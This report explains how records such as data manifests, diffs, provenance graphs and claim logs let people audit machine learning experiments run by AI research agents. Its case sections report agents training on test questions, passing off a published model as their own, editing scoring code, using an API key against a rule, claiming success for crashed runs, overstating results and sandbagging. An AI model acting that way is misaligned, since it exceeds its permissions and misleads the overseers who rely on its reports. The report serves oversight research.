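# Making AI-run machine learning experiments auditable by human reviewers

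## What is an AI-run experiment, and what would it mean to audit one?

A machine learning experiment trains a computer model in a particular way and measures how well it performs. For most of the field's history, a person chose each step. AI systems now do much of this work. They write the training code, start the training, read the score and choose what to try next. An AI system that does this without a person directing each step is called a research agent. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, counts a system as an agent if it selects the next action itself within at least one stage of the research, rather than having a person drive every step by prompting.

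Auditing an AI-run experiment means checking, from records, whether the reported result is right and whether the agent stayed within its permissions. Audits are needed largely because agents work quickly. An agent can finish a hundred small experiments overnight, and a person who wasn't watching has only the records to go on. Ding and colleagues build their survey around this problem, asking what agents can do without human judgment, "and how would a reviewer know?"

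### One experiment from start to finish

Most experiments on language models start from a base model, one already trained on a very large body of text. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes it as a starting point for fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers it multiplies other values by when turning an input into an output. A large model has billions of weights, and training adjusts them.

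Suppose a researcher wants a base model to answer chemistry questions better. She collects a few thousand questions with correct answers as training data and chooses the training settings. The learning rate controls how far each correction moves the model's weights, and the batch size is the number of examples the model processes before each correction. She also picks a random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. A different seed gives a slightly different model and a slightly different score, so a small gain may be due to the seed alone.

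During training, the program periodically saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The researcher can reload a checkpoint to resume after a crash, or to use an earlier version that did better than the last. A run is one execution of the job with fixed code, data, settings and seed.

To find out whether the model has learned chemistry or just memorised her questions, she needs questions that were not in the training data. She sets aside a validation set to check the model repeatedly while she is still making changes, and a test set to check it at the end. *Datasets*, a page in Google's machine learning course, recommends this split but warns that both sets "wear out" with use. Each time she keeps a change because the validation score went up, part of the rise may be luck with those particular questions. Over many such choices the luck adds up, and the score overstates how well the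 model would do on new questions.

The same page gives an example of a worse problem. A spam filter reaches 99% precision on its training emails and, suspiciously, the same on its test emails. Many of the test emails are duplicates of training emails, because the developer forgot to remove repeated messages before splitting the data. The presence of test examples, or close copies of them, in the training data is usually called contamination.

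At the end the researcher reports the test score next to a baseline, the score that her method has to beat.

### When an agent runs the loop

Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) is a small published example of an agent doing all this. It has three main files. One prepares the data and contains the scoring code, and Karpathy labels it "do not modify". Another contains the model and the training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it. The third is a page of plain-language instructions, which is the only part the human writes. The agent edits the training file, trains a small language model for exactly five minutes, and reads the score. The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of the validation text, so lower is better. The agent keeps the edit if the score has improved, discards it if not, and starts again. It runs about twelve experiments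 an hour, or about a hundred overnight. Every decision to keep or discard an edit depends on the validation score, so the wear that Google describes can occur within a single night.

*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), on coding agents that build medical models, includes an instruction file for a similar loop. The agent edits the code and commits the change, which saves a snapshot of the code in a version history. It then runs the training, sends all output to a log file and searches that file for the score. If it finds no score, the run has crashed, and the agent reads the last fifty lines of the log and attempts a repair. Finally, the agent records its own result in a table. The instructions require it to leave this table out of the version history, so the history would not show a later change to an entry.

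Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training time. The 20 changes gave an 11% speed-up when applied together to a larger model, which is some evidence that they were not flukes of the small model. Critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that search automatically for good settings and model designs. Karpathy answered that his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from its earlier experiments. This difference causes most of the difficulty in auditing. AutoML, as Ding and colleagues point out, searches a constrained space with success criteria that a program can check. A reviewer can therefore know in advance what kinds of thing such a search might try, but can't do so for an agent that can write any code.

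*Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) points out that purpose-built research frameworks, with their set experiment cycles and stored state, can make an agent's research easier to follow. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, by Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), agents submitted 1,197 trials across three training tasks. After the initial setup, no human chose a trial, edited the code, overrode a score or repaired a failure. The log records each trial's hypothesis, a summary of the code change, the score, the status, the timing and the reason for any crash. Only 45 trials produced an improvement that the system kept. The log also includes the 592 trials that ran properly but improved nothing.

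Ning and colleagues also moved the scoring outside the agents' control. In the task where the aim was to train an image classifier faster, a separate script timed the training code. This blocks the crudest way to fake a result, which is to print a better number, but validation data still becomes less reliable with repeated use. In the largest task, agents ran 900 trials to lower the score on the same fixed problem, and the best trial improved on the starting point by 0.81%. A reviewer would want to see a gain of that size, picked from that many attempts, repeated on fresh data. The log also contains both scores, which are measured independently of the agent, and hypotheses, which are the agent's own account of what it was doing.

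### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, the person responsible for a project allows an agent to fine-tune base model B on an approved dataset D, using at most 10 GPU-hours. (A GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor, the type of chip used for most training.) The agent may use the test set only for the final score. It works overnight, and in the morning it reports that the fine-tuned model scores 61.4% on the test set, against a baseline of 58.0%, B's score before fine-tuning. If the test set has 1,000 questions, the fine-tuned model answers 614 correctly, compared with 580 for B.

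The agent's report could look the same whether the experiment was sound or had any of four kinds of problem that a reviewer may need to notice.

The agent may have made an honest error. Suppose the script that measured the baseline cut off long answers and marked them wrong, and B's real score is 60.9%. The improvement then shrinks from 3.4 points to half a point.

The agent may instead have taken a shortcut, raising the score without doing the task as intended. For example, it may have found the test questions in a neighbouring folder and trained the model on them, so the model learned those answers rather than the subject. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that researchers have long known that AI systems find and exploit loopholes in the tasks people give them. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, this is called reward hacking.

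An unapproved training change is a difference in model, data, method or budget from what the responsible person authorised. The agent might have started from a newer checkpoint than B, mixed in a second dataset, or used 14 GPU-hours. The 61.4% can be a sound measurement in all these cases, but the agent did not have permission for the change, and permission often reflects a check that someone made. If a colleague had examined D for private or dangerous material, that check would not have covered the second dataset. The categories overlap, since training on the test questions is a shortcut and also an unapproved training change, because those questions are not part of D.

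Finally, the agent may have been sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability while appearing to try. In that case, it could have reached 66% but chose settings it had reason to expect would do worse, then presented 61.4% as its best effort. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) separates two forms of sandbagging. A model may hide a dangerous capability during a test to avoid restrictions, or hold back effort on work that safety depends on, such as security review or alignment research. A research agent running someone's experiment is in a position to do the second. A reviewer looking only for results that are too good will miss sandbagging.

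### Which of these depend on intent?

A reviewer can establish a shortcut or an unapproved training change by checking what happened, such as whether the test questions were in the training data or whether the job used 14 GPU-hours. The definition of a shortcut includes the words "as intended", but they refer to what the person who set the task intended.

Sandbagging cannot be established this way, because a poor learning rate produces the same run whether the AI chose it on purpose or out of ignorance. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) treats telling sandbagging from incompetence as a statistical problem, to be solved using only the model's behaviour when nobody has access to its weights. Calling an error honest is also a judgement about intent, since it rules out bad intent.

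The same difficulty arises with people under US rules on research misconduct. Under guidance from the federal Office of Research Integrity, ORI (2025), honest error is not misconduct, and apparent misconduct may turn out to be honest error. According to Foley & Lardner's *Research Misconduct*, a law firm summary, a finding of misconduct under the office's current rule requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. "Knowingly" means with awareness of the act, and "recklessly" means with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

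These standards apply only partly to agents. An inquiry can question a scientist about her state of mind, but a reviewer of an agent has mainly its trace, the time-ordered record of its messages, tool calls, file changes and outputs. If the trace shows the agent identifying a file as the test questions and, ten minutes later, adding that file to the training data, the reviewer can say it did so knowingly without settling whether machines have minds. Intent is harder to infer from a trace, and people who try need ordinary cases for comparison. For this reason, METR's *MALT* (2025), a collection of agent transcripts that reviewers labelled for behaviour such as reward hacking and sandbagging, includes a large set of confirmed benign runs. It makes sense to ask what happened before asking why, because if the test questions were in the training data, the 61.4% result is worthless whatever the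 agent intended.

### What counts as an audit

In an audit, someone who did not do the work examines it using records. In the invented case, the auditor has to establish which checkpoint, questions and scoring code were used to produce each score, the 61.4% and the 58.0%. She also has to establish what the agent trained on, from what starting point, and for how many GPU-hours.

How hard may this be before the work no longer deserves the name auditable? Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, give a strict answer. A research agent is auditable, on their definition, if independent reviewers can verify whether its claims are correct with effort

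$$E_{\text{verify}} \ll E_{\text{generate}},$$

that is, with far less effort than it took to produce them. The reviewers may use only the agent's outputs, the sources it cites, and a structured record of provenance, meaning the history of how a result came about. In this record every claim links back, through the reasoning steps, to the evidence for it, and each link carries a label such as "supports" or "contradicts". A system fails if reviewers have to run the experiments again or piece the reasoning together by hand from logs. Behind this lies the experience of evaluators who spent hours in one agent's code and logs to expose a single misleading claim, at a cost close to that of doing the research themselves.

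Rasheed and colleagues supplement the definition with four measures. Provenance coverage is the fraction of claims with a complete path back to their evidence. If the 61.4% can be traced to a recorded run but the 58.0% can't be traced to anything, coverage for those two claims is one half. Provenance soundness is the share of citations in which the source supports the claim, and contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts in the evidence that the agent reports. Audit effort is the average number of minutes an expert needs to check a claim. The definition doesn't specify the unit of effort or how large the gap must be, which matters more as agents get cheaper. If a claim costs a few cents to generate and takes an expert half an hour to check, hardly anything meets the definition, unless $E_{\text{generate}}$ means the effort a human would have needed.

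Applying this to machine learning experiments raises another difficulty. Rasheed and colleagues were writing about deep research agents, which search the literature and write reports. Much of the evidence for those reports consists of published papers, which exist whether or not the agent describes them correctly. The evidence for the 61.4% is a run that the agent launched and perhaps logged, so a claim can be correctly linked to a log entry that is itself false.

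The reproducibility tradition in science mainly uses a different test, re-execution, which means running the recorded code again on the recorded inputs to see whether it gives the same result. This requires more than published code. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working systems and found that code was available for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution traces that an outsider needs to reproduce a run were available for only 38%. Re-execution checks the score without relying on the agent's report. However, it can take a lot of compute. Repeating the fine-tuning of B could use up to another 10 GPU-hours, and the definition by Rasheed and colleagues rules out this sort of resource use.

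The rest of this report uses both standards. Checking against the records is quick enough to do for every claim an agent makes, while re-execution is worth the computing time for only a few. Neither can replace the other. For example, if the agent trained on the test questions, a faithful re-run will still return about 61.4%.

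## What goes wrong when AI agents run machine learning experiments?

Some research agents do train on the test questions. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a job much like the one in the invented case, raising a base model's score on a chosen test. Each agent had ten hours on one H100, a powerful graphics processor, and unrestricted internet access, but no starter code or training data.

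The study tested each of four base models, with between 1.7 and 4 billion weights, on seven subjects ranging from competition mathematics to medical advice, which gives 28 combinations of model and test. Rank and colleagues ran each leading agent three times on every combination, or 84 times in total.

The instructions forbade the agents to train on test questions or answers, change the scoring script, or start from any model except the one supplied. The last rule was necessary because the makers of these base models also publish instruction-tuned versions, which are already trained to follow requests. An agent could download one and get a good score without doing any training.

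A second AI agent read the code from each run and judged whether the first agent had trained on test data or used a forbidden model. If so, Rank and colleagues replaced the run's score with the score of the untrained base model.

The untrained models averaged 7.5% across the tests. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, raised this to 23.2%, while the official instruction-tuned versions averaged 51.1%. The later version of *PostTrainBench*, for the machine learning conference ICML, gives 27.9% for the best agent and the same 51.1% for the official models.

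Part of the agents' gain was easy to get, because base models often know an answer but write it in the wrong format, and a little training fixes that. When Rank and colleagues instead put a few worked examples in the prompt, the untrained models averaged 18.1%. The agents' 23.2% is 5 points above that baseline, compared with nearly 16 points above the lower one.

The agents mostly did ordinary engineering. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 was training a model for HumanEval, a test of short programming problems. It found public training data and wrote a filter to remove examples that contained HumanEval functions. Its first training job, on 203,178 examples, ran out of time after almost six hours. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, tried again, and eventually raised the model's score from 0% to 37.3%.

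### Training on the test

When Rank and colleagues extended the evaluation to more agents, the judge raised 23 contamination flags across five agents. Opus 4.6 received 12 of the flags in its 84 runs, including eight on HumanEval. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro received none.

Most often, the agent downloaded the test set and trained on it. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and repeated them ten times in the training data. It wrote in a code comment that the purpose was "to overfit to GPQA", meaning to memorise the test. A data manifest would expose this by showing the reviewer that GPQA was among the training files. The manifest lists every file a run trained on, with a hash of each one. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes.

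Other agents wrote test questions directly into the scripts that prepared their training data. A manifest would list only a file that the agent had made, so the reviewer would need the file itself, exactly as the training job read it, to compare it with the test. She would also need the contents of the public collection of coding exercises that Opus 4.6 trained on, because some of the exercises derive from HumanEval problems. The collection's name doesn't show this, and the agent may not have known it.

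Some of the flagged behaviour is closer to normal practice. Opus 4.6 looked up which questions its model had failed on BFCL, a test of whether a model can write correct commands for other software, and wrote training examples aimed at those failures. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 read the marking criteria for the medical test and wrote training data to match. Rank and colleagues count both as contamination. Human researchers also study their models' mistakes and collect more examples of that kind, but they should use a validation set for this, not the test itself as these agents did.

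The judge's instructions allowed an agent to view test questions as long as it didn't use them in training, but it is unclear whether this permits training on examples modelled on them. Comparing the training and test files may not show whether an agent did this, because the training data need not contain any test questions. The trace is more useful because it can show the agent reading the failed questions and then writing similar examples.

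Rank and colleagues see a correlation between capability and rule-breaking because their highest-scoring agent received the most flags. Relying on this correlation would be a mistake.

 

Opus 4.6 had 12 flags in 84 runs, or one for every seven runs, but it had three times as many runs as some of the others. Kimi K2.5 ran only once on each combination, 28 runs in all, and broke the rules on four different tests. It therefore broke them in at least one run in seven, although it scored only 10.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may have missed some violations and raised false alarms.

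### A substituted model and a broken rule

After repeatedly failing to fine-tune the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official instruction-tuned version as its own result. It gave its reasons in a note in the script, so anyone who read the code could find out. Without the note, a reviewer could still have detected the substitution by comparing the hash of the submitted weights with the hash of the published model. This check works only for an exact copy, because any further training changes the weights and therefore the hash.

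In early trials with simpler instructions, an agent running in OpenAI's Codex software edited the scoring code to raise its own score. A diff, a line-by-line comparison of two versions of a file, would show such an edit. In response to these early failures, Rank and colleagues tightened the instructions and added the judge.

One violation, unauthorized use of an OpenAI API key, fell outside the judge's instructions, which covered only test data and forbidden models. The agents had a working key because some of the tests used an OpenAI model to mark open-ended answers. A notice in the scoring script prohibited any other use of the key.

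GPT-5.1 Codex Max was training a model for creative writing under this rule. About two and a half hours in, it noted that generating training data with the API was disallowed and switched to public datasets. It did not mention the rule after that. Several attempts then produced models that wrote garbled text. At about hour seven, the agent considered using the API to produce 200 to 500 training examples, then ran a script that called the API.

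Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the agent's context window, the limited amount of text a language model can process at once. In long sessions, the software around the model compresses earlier text to make room. To check whether the rule was still there at hour seven, a reviewer would need a record of the exact text the model received then, not just a trace of what the agent wrote and did.

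### Experiments that shrink

Opus 4.5 cut its training data from 203,178 examples to 20,000. This broke no rule, because nobody had specified an amount, but the same cut can ruin an experiment meant to reproduce a published result.

*Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies 30 attempts by an agent to reproduce well-known machine learning methods. Its system, ABE-Ralph, starts each experiment from a written contract that lists the original paper's claims, the datasets, the baselines, the expected scores, the essential parts of the method and the computing budget. The contract makes it possible to tell an acceptable adjustment from one that changes the experiment. If a job runs out of memory, for instance, the agent may process fewer images at a time, but it may not shrink the images from 256 pixels across to 64.

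After the run, ABE-Ralph makes three checks. A program looks for the essential parts of the method in the code, and an AI reviewer compares the agent's report with the paper's claims. The remaining check concerns the scores. Let $m_t$ be the new method's score in the reproduction and $m_b$ the baseline's, with asterisks for the scores in the original paper. The reproduction passes if

$$\operatorname{sign}(m_t-m_b)=\operatorname{sign}(m_t^*-m_b^*) \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{|m_t-m_t^*|}{|m_t^*|}\le\epsilon,$$

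that is, if the same method wins and its score is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the original. Suppose a paper reported 61.4% against a baseline of 58.0%, and the tolerance is 5%. A reproduction with 59% against 57% passes. One with 59% against 60% fails, because the baseline now wins. However, the algorithm that Yu and colleagues give for this step in their appendix is weaker than the formula. It checks only that the expected datasets and method appear in the results file.

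Thirteen of the 30 runs came out clean, and the other 17 had at least one failure:

- Sixteen left part of the experiment undone.
- Six changed the training or evaluation procedure without authorisation.
- Five omitted or replaced a core part of the method or comparison.
- Four reversed the original conclusion or weakened the standard for it, usually after running at a much smaller scale.
- Two had a naming error in their results, on top of other failures.

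In one of the runs with an altered procedure, the agent was supposed to fine-tune PEGASUS, a model for summarising text, from a published checkpoint. The download failed, so the agent trained the model from scratch on 50,000 examples. PEGASUS then did far worse than the models it had outperformed in the original paper. This comparison did not test the original claim, which depended on the checkpoint's pretraining. A diff between the planned and actual settings would show the missing checkpoint.

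Another agent tried to reproduce PPO, a reinforcement learning method, on simulated robots, but all nine runs crashed. Its report still claimed success at this kind of control, based on the much simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart. A reviewer could reject the claim just by checking the status of the nine jobs.

Yu and colleagues also report that agents replaced learned components with simple lookups, but their evidence is shaky because the main text and the appendix describe different failures. Their example is RAG, a method in which a model retrieves documents before it answers. According to the main text, the answering model failed and the agent substituted a search for exact text matches, which reached the expected score without training. According to the appendix, the model answered from memory when retrieval failed, and got 1.8% of answers right, compared with 42.1% when retrieval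 worked. A diff of the code would show whether the agent had removed the model.

The share of runs with a failure, 57%, is not a rate of deception either, because ABE-Ralph assigns failure types by searching its verification results for phrases such as "from scratch". A change that the agent openly explained can therefore get the same label as one it left out of its report. The published sample contract also specifies a laptop graphics processor with 8 GB of memory and fewer passes through the data than in the original work. Under these limits, some incomplete experiments are the fault of whoever set the task.

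### A hundred research tasks

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu et al., 2026) covers more of the research process, from the first idea to the agent's review of its own report. Its 100 tasks come from published papers in seven sciences. For each task, the agent received the background and an unsolved problem, but not the paper's findings. Thirty tasks had a score to improve, and 70 were open-ended. Eight combinations of AI model and agent software attempted every task, producing 800 traces with the accompanying code, data and reports.

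Human experts read complete runs and sorted the failures they found into 45 types. An AI judge then applied these categories to all 800 runs, citing a log line, file or number for each failure. Four of the most common types were:

| Failure | Share of runs |
|---|---:|
| The agent found a serious flaw in its work but did not correct it | 82.5% |
| It overstated its results or concealed negative ones | 78.1% |
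| Its code did not match the method it described | 72.1% |
| It took a shortcut, or tested its idea in a way that could not fail | 69.0% |

One agent opened its abstract with a finding even though it called that finding "uninterpretable" in its review. The agent had compared a simple model for forecasting a building's heating and cooling load with a neural network, and reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network had hardly learned anything. It explained under 8% of the variation in the data, and the agent itself noted that more than 60% was typical. In the same review, the agent called this baseline "almost certainly broken".

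On another task, an agent had to learn to solve equations from example data. The task's documentation gave the exact solution to one of the equations, so the agent submitted code that used that formula and had no training step. The error was close to zero, so the score alone would suggest excellent learning.

These rates need careful interpretation. The judge recorded 12,712 failures, about 16 per run, so the categories are broad, and a run can contain several failures and still have a usable result. The tasks also cover much more than machine learning. On 50 runs that experts had labelled, the judge found 81% of the failures they had marked, and 85% of its findings agreed with theirs. The experts had also used those 50 runs to refine the categories, so the judge may do worse on new runs.

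An AI model that saw only the transcript, in a single pass, found 64% of the failures in the same 50 runs. The difference is some evidence that fuller records help, although the judge also had detailed instructions and could run code. Fei and colleagues conclude that the evidence against most false claims is already in the agent's own folder, but nobody has compared it with the report. Records help less with things the agent never considered, such as a second explanation for its results, because no file will contain them.

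The systems differed most in how often they made up results. Fei and colleagues found invented results in 3 of Claude Opus 4.8's 100 runs and in 36 of Qwen3.7-max's. The most common failures appeared at similar rates in all eight systems, so reviewers would still need to check a stronger model's runs.

### Matching failures to records

No single record exposes all these failures. The table gives the most direct evidence for each.

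| Failure | Record | What the reviewer looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a public test set | Data manifest | The test set's name or hash |
| Test questions inside the agent's own data | Data manifest and a saved copy of the training file | Overlap with the test questions |
| Training examples modelled on test questions | Trace | The agent reading test questions before writing examples |
| Submitting an existing model | Weights hash | A match with a published model |
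| Editing the scoring code | Diff | Any change from the approved version |
| Forbidden use of an API | Trace and the provider's usage log | Calls from outside the scoring script |
| Less data or training than planned | Data manifest and a diff of the settings | Differences from the approved plan |
| Replacing part of the method | Diff of the code | A component that is missing or never runs |
| Claiming success for crashed runs | Trace, including job status | Failed jobs behind a positive claim |
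| Ignoring a known flaw | Trace and final report | A warning that never reached the conclusions |

Several rows require an approved version to compare against. A diff can show that an agent used 20,000 examples, but a reviewer can't call this a violation unless someone wrote down how many it was supposed to use.

### Confusion or cheating?

Many of the agents were arguably confused. The public copy of BFCL has a subset labelled "train" that contains the test questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on it, apparently because it trusted the label, and contaminated its results for three of the four base models. Its misuse of the API may have resulted from lost context. Agents also followed the rules in many cases where breaking them would have helped. One Claude agent noticed that the instruction-tuned Qwen model was good at the assigned task, reread its instructions, and went back to the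 base model.

Confusion does not explain every case. MiniMax M2.5 wrote that it meant to overfit to the test, and Kimi K2.5 knew that it was submitting a model it had not trained. The reviewer needs the same evidence whether or not the agent was confused. The data manifest shows whether the test questions were in the training data, and the trace then helps her decide what to fix. Someone can correct a misleading label, but clearer labels won't help if the agent understood the rule and ignored it. In that case, she may have to put the test data out of the agent's reach.

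The evidence can also show that an agent did nothing wrong. GPT-5.1 Codex Max produced one of the most impressive results in *PostTrainBench*, training Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's instruction-tuned version. Since flagged runs received the base model's score, the judge presumably found nothing wrong with this one. But the mix-up over the "train" subset involved the same agent and the same test, so a sceptical reader would want to see the data manifest for the 89% run.

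## What should be recorded about each run, and who should keep the record?

A data manifest and a diff help a reviewer only if she knows they belong to the run that produced the reported score. In the invented example, she needs the provenance of the 61.4%, meaning a record of the specific data, code and actions that produced it.

### Provenance as a graph

*PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, describes provenance using three types of thing. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as one version of a dataset. An activity, such as a training run, takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity and can be a person, an organisation or software, so the term covers more than research agents.

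Named relations join these things into a graph. For the invented case, the graph would contain the following links:

- The training run *used* checkpoint B, dataset D, the training script and the settings file.
- The fine-tuned checkpoint *was generated by* the training run and *was derived from* B.
- One evaluation *used* the fine-tuned checkpoint, the test set and the scoring script. The 61.4% *was generated by* this evaluation.
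- Another evaluation *used* B, the test set and the scoring script. The 58.0% *was generated by* this one.
- All three activities *were associated with* the research agent, which *acted on behalf of* the person responsible for the project.

A reviewer can start at the 61.4% result and follow the links back to everything that went into it. If the job had trained on the test file, the training run would also link to the test set. If the baseline script had cut off long answers, the two evaluations would link to different scripts or different settings.

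PROV can also record the plan, meaning the steps an agent intended to follow. Because plans can change, PROV treats the plan as an entity with its own history. If someone raised the limit from 10 GPU-hours to 14, the graph can show whether they did so before or after the agent used more than 10.

A "used" link does not prove that the input affected the output. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas, so the painting does not derive from that paint even though the painter used it. Similarly, a training job might open the test file only to count the questions. The link gives the reviewer a reason to look at the code, but it doesn't prove that the agent misused the file.

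A graph of jobs and files can also miss test data that was used in training, which is a more serious problem. Some agents in *PostTrainBench* typed test questions into the scripts that prepared their training data. The training job then never opened the test set, so the graph would show no link between them. It would leave out what happened in the agent's session, where the model read the questions and wrote them out again.

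*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to cover such steps. Its graph includes every call to a language model as an activity that used a prompt and generated a response. It links each call to the tools that the agent ran as a result, and those tools to the files they produced. It also records where each task ran and how much processor time it took. With these additions, the graph contains a path from the test set through the model's response to the training file.

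The preliminary evaluation of PROV-AGENT used a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where a language model helps choose the settings for each layer. Each choice affects the next, so one bad answer can affect thousands of layers. PROV-AGENT's graph lets an engineer trace a fault back to the prompt and data behind it. Errors can spread in the same way when a research agent builds each experiment on the last. The first version of PROV-AGENT recorded only a name and identifier for the agent itself, which is too little for an audit because the model behind a name can change.

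### The fields of a run record

The graph needs a precise description of each run. A complete run record has eleven fields.

| Field | What it holds | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Code commit | The identifier of the saved code, and any unsaved edits | Which training and scoring code ran |
| Resolved settings | Every setting in force, including defaults | Whether both models had the same test conditions |
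| Data hashes | A hash of every file the run read | Whether it read anything besides D |
| Software environment | Versions of all libraries and drivers | Whether a changed library explains a changed score |
| Hardware | The type and number of processors | Whether the GPU-hours add up |
| Seed | Every random seed | Whether a repeat starts from the same random choices |
| Parent checkpoint | A hash of the starting weights | Whether the run began from B |
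| Instruction | The exact task, permissions and budget | What the agent had leave to do |
| Trace | The agent's messages, tool calls and file changes | Which steps led to the run |
| Outputs | The new weights, individual answers, scores and job status | Whether the score follows from the answers |
| Cost | Start and end times, GPU-hours and paid services | Whether the run stayed within budget |

"Resolved" settings are the values the program actually used, wherever they came from. Suppose the script for the baseline limited answers to 200 words by default, and the script for the fine-tuned model allowed 2,000. The agent never set the baseline's limit, so it wouldn't appear in a settings file that listed only the agent's choices. A list of resolved settings would show both limits, and the reviewer would find the error that made the baseline look worse than it was.

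Individual answers are useful for the same reason. With all 1,000, she can see that many of B's stop mid-sentence, and she can regrade the answers without rerunning either model.

The record of each run has to identify both the AI model being trained and the one doing the research. The position paper *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) recommends recording the research model's name and exact version, its system prompt (the standing instructions it works under), its sampling settings, and, if it runs on a company's servers, the address and date of access. The date matters because companies can change a model without changing its name.

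The trace should also contain the model's input, because the software may lose a rule when it compresses a long session. This probably happened before the API misuse in *PostTrainBench*. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a record for each compression that lists which constraints survived and which did not, and includes a hash of the full transcript with a pointer to where it is stored.

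The record should also include permissions. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) puts human decisions in the same log as technical events. An approval entry lists who gave it, why, what it applies to and any conditions. A waiver permits a departure from the usual rules for a limited time or purpose. In the invented case, a waiver for four extra GPU-hours, dated before the agent used them, would show that a 14-hour run was an approved change.

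### What experiment trackers leave out

Existing software can fill in part of this record. When a training script contains the line `mlflow.autolog()`, MLflow, a widely used open-source experiment tracker, automatically saves standard scores, settings, important files such as the trained model, software versions, the code's commit hash and the name of the file that launched the run. According to its documentation, MLflow 3 also saves the library's default values for settings that nobody chose, which would help with an error like the 200-word limit.

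Mo reports that Weights & Biases, a commercial tracker, also captures settings, scores and files automatically, but thinks both products serve engineering better than scientific verification. Ojewale and colleagues complain that trackers usually leave out who approved a change, on what conditions and why.

Trackers also omit most of what an agent did between runs. For example, a tracker might show that the learning rate dropped from 0.0001 in run 36 to 0.00002 in run 37. It would not show whether the agent changed the rate after reading the training log or after looking at the test score, which it had permission to use only at the end.

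Separate tracing tools, including one from Weights & Biases, record prompts, responses and tool calls. A laboratory that uses both a tracing tool and an experiment tracker may still have no link between message 212 in a trace and run 37 in the tracker, unless someone has set up a shared identifier.

Automatic logging is also weaker when an agent writes the script, because the agent decides whether to include the line that turns logging on. What MLflow saves also depends on the library in use, and it may detect little if the agent writes its own training procedure. The commit hash identifies the last committed version of the code, which may not be the version that ran if the agent edited the code after committing. These problems can arise without bad intent. For example, an agent fixing a crash could delete the logging line because it caused the error.

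### Recording claims as well as runs

A reviewer usually starts with a claim in a report, such as "fine-tuning improved accuracy by 3.4 points", but neither trackers nor tracing tools have an entry for that claim. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, Argonne National Laboratory, August 2026) proposes adding one. The proposal covers physical laboratories as well as machine learning.

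The basic unit of the record is the artifact, which is any product of research that someone might want to inspect, such as a dataset, a script, a draft or a single claim. Every version of an artifact gets its own identifier and a hash of its contents. The record also includes each step that made one artifact from others, each verdict on an artifact, each decision to keep or discard one, and each human intervention. The entry for a verdict includes the name of the person or the version of the program that gave it. A later verdict can disagree with an earlier one but doesn't overwrite it.

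In one of their examples, an agent's draft reports a score of 87.4. The log entry for this claim links to the results table from run 7 and gives the number's position in the table. A checking program finds 84.7 there and adds a verdict that the claim has failed. A reviewer can find this claim by searching for failed ones, without reading hundreds of model calls. She can also search for claims with no evidence.

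Recording everything in this detail would take a lot of resources, so Yin and colleagues suggest tiers. Most artifacts would get only an identifier and a hash, which take almost no resources to record. Selected claims would get full links to their evidence, down to the value the agent took from a table. More detailed records, suited to the particular science, would be added when an audit needed them. In the invented case, a discarded draft of the training script would be in the lowest tier, while the 61.4% and the 58.0% would have links to the answers that support them.

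If the agent decides which claims get the fuller treatment, its weakest claims may stay in the least detailed tier, so a rule such as "every number in the abstract" would be safer. Yin and colleagues regard the size of the units as the hardest open question, since each field would need conventions for what deserves its own entry. The records would be worth keeping only if they made review easier. Yin and colleagues propose a sensible test, which is to give reviewers the same manuscripts with and without these records and measure how long they take to find unsupported claims.

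The proposal is close to Rasheed and colleagues' standard and has the same weakness, which is that a claim can be correctly linked to a false results table. Whether reviewers should trust the table depends on who wrote it.

### Logs that the agent writes

In many projects the agent keeps its own log. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to use AI agents to turn a machine learning idea into a finished paper. Three failed, and a conference for AI-written research accepted the paper from the fourth. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran the experiments and wrote a log at the end of each session.

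The instruction for this log required the agent to list the tasks it had finished, the decisions it had made with reasons, and the files it had created or changed. The agent had to add a new entry each time and leave old entries unchanged, but only its compliance protected them. The instruction also had no heading for failed attempts, so an agent could follow it exactly and still leave out a failed experiment.

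The logs helped the agents keep track of long projects, as intended, but were less suitable as evidence. Trehan and Chopra found that their agents repeatedly declared success when the results had plainly failed. They traced this to the evaluation step, where an AI model read the coding agent's report files instead of the raw experimental output. The overly optimistic reports skewed the evaluation, which in turn led to drafts that claimed "seminal contributions". Trehan and Chopra advise judging results from raw logs and original data.

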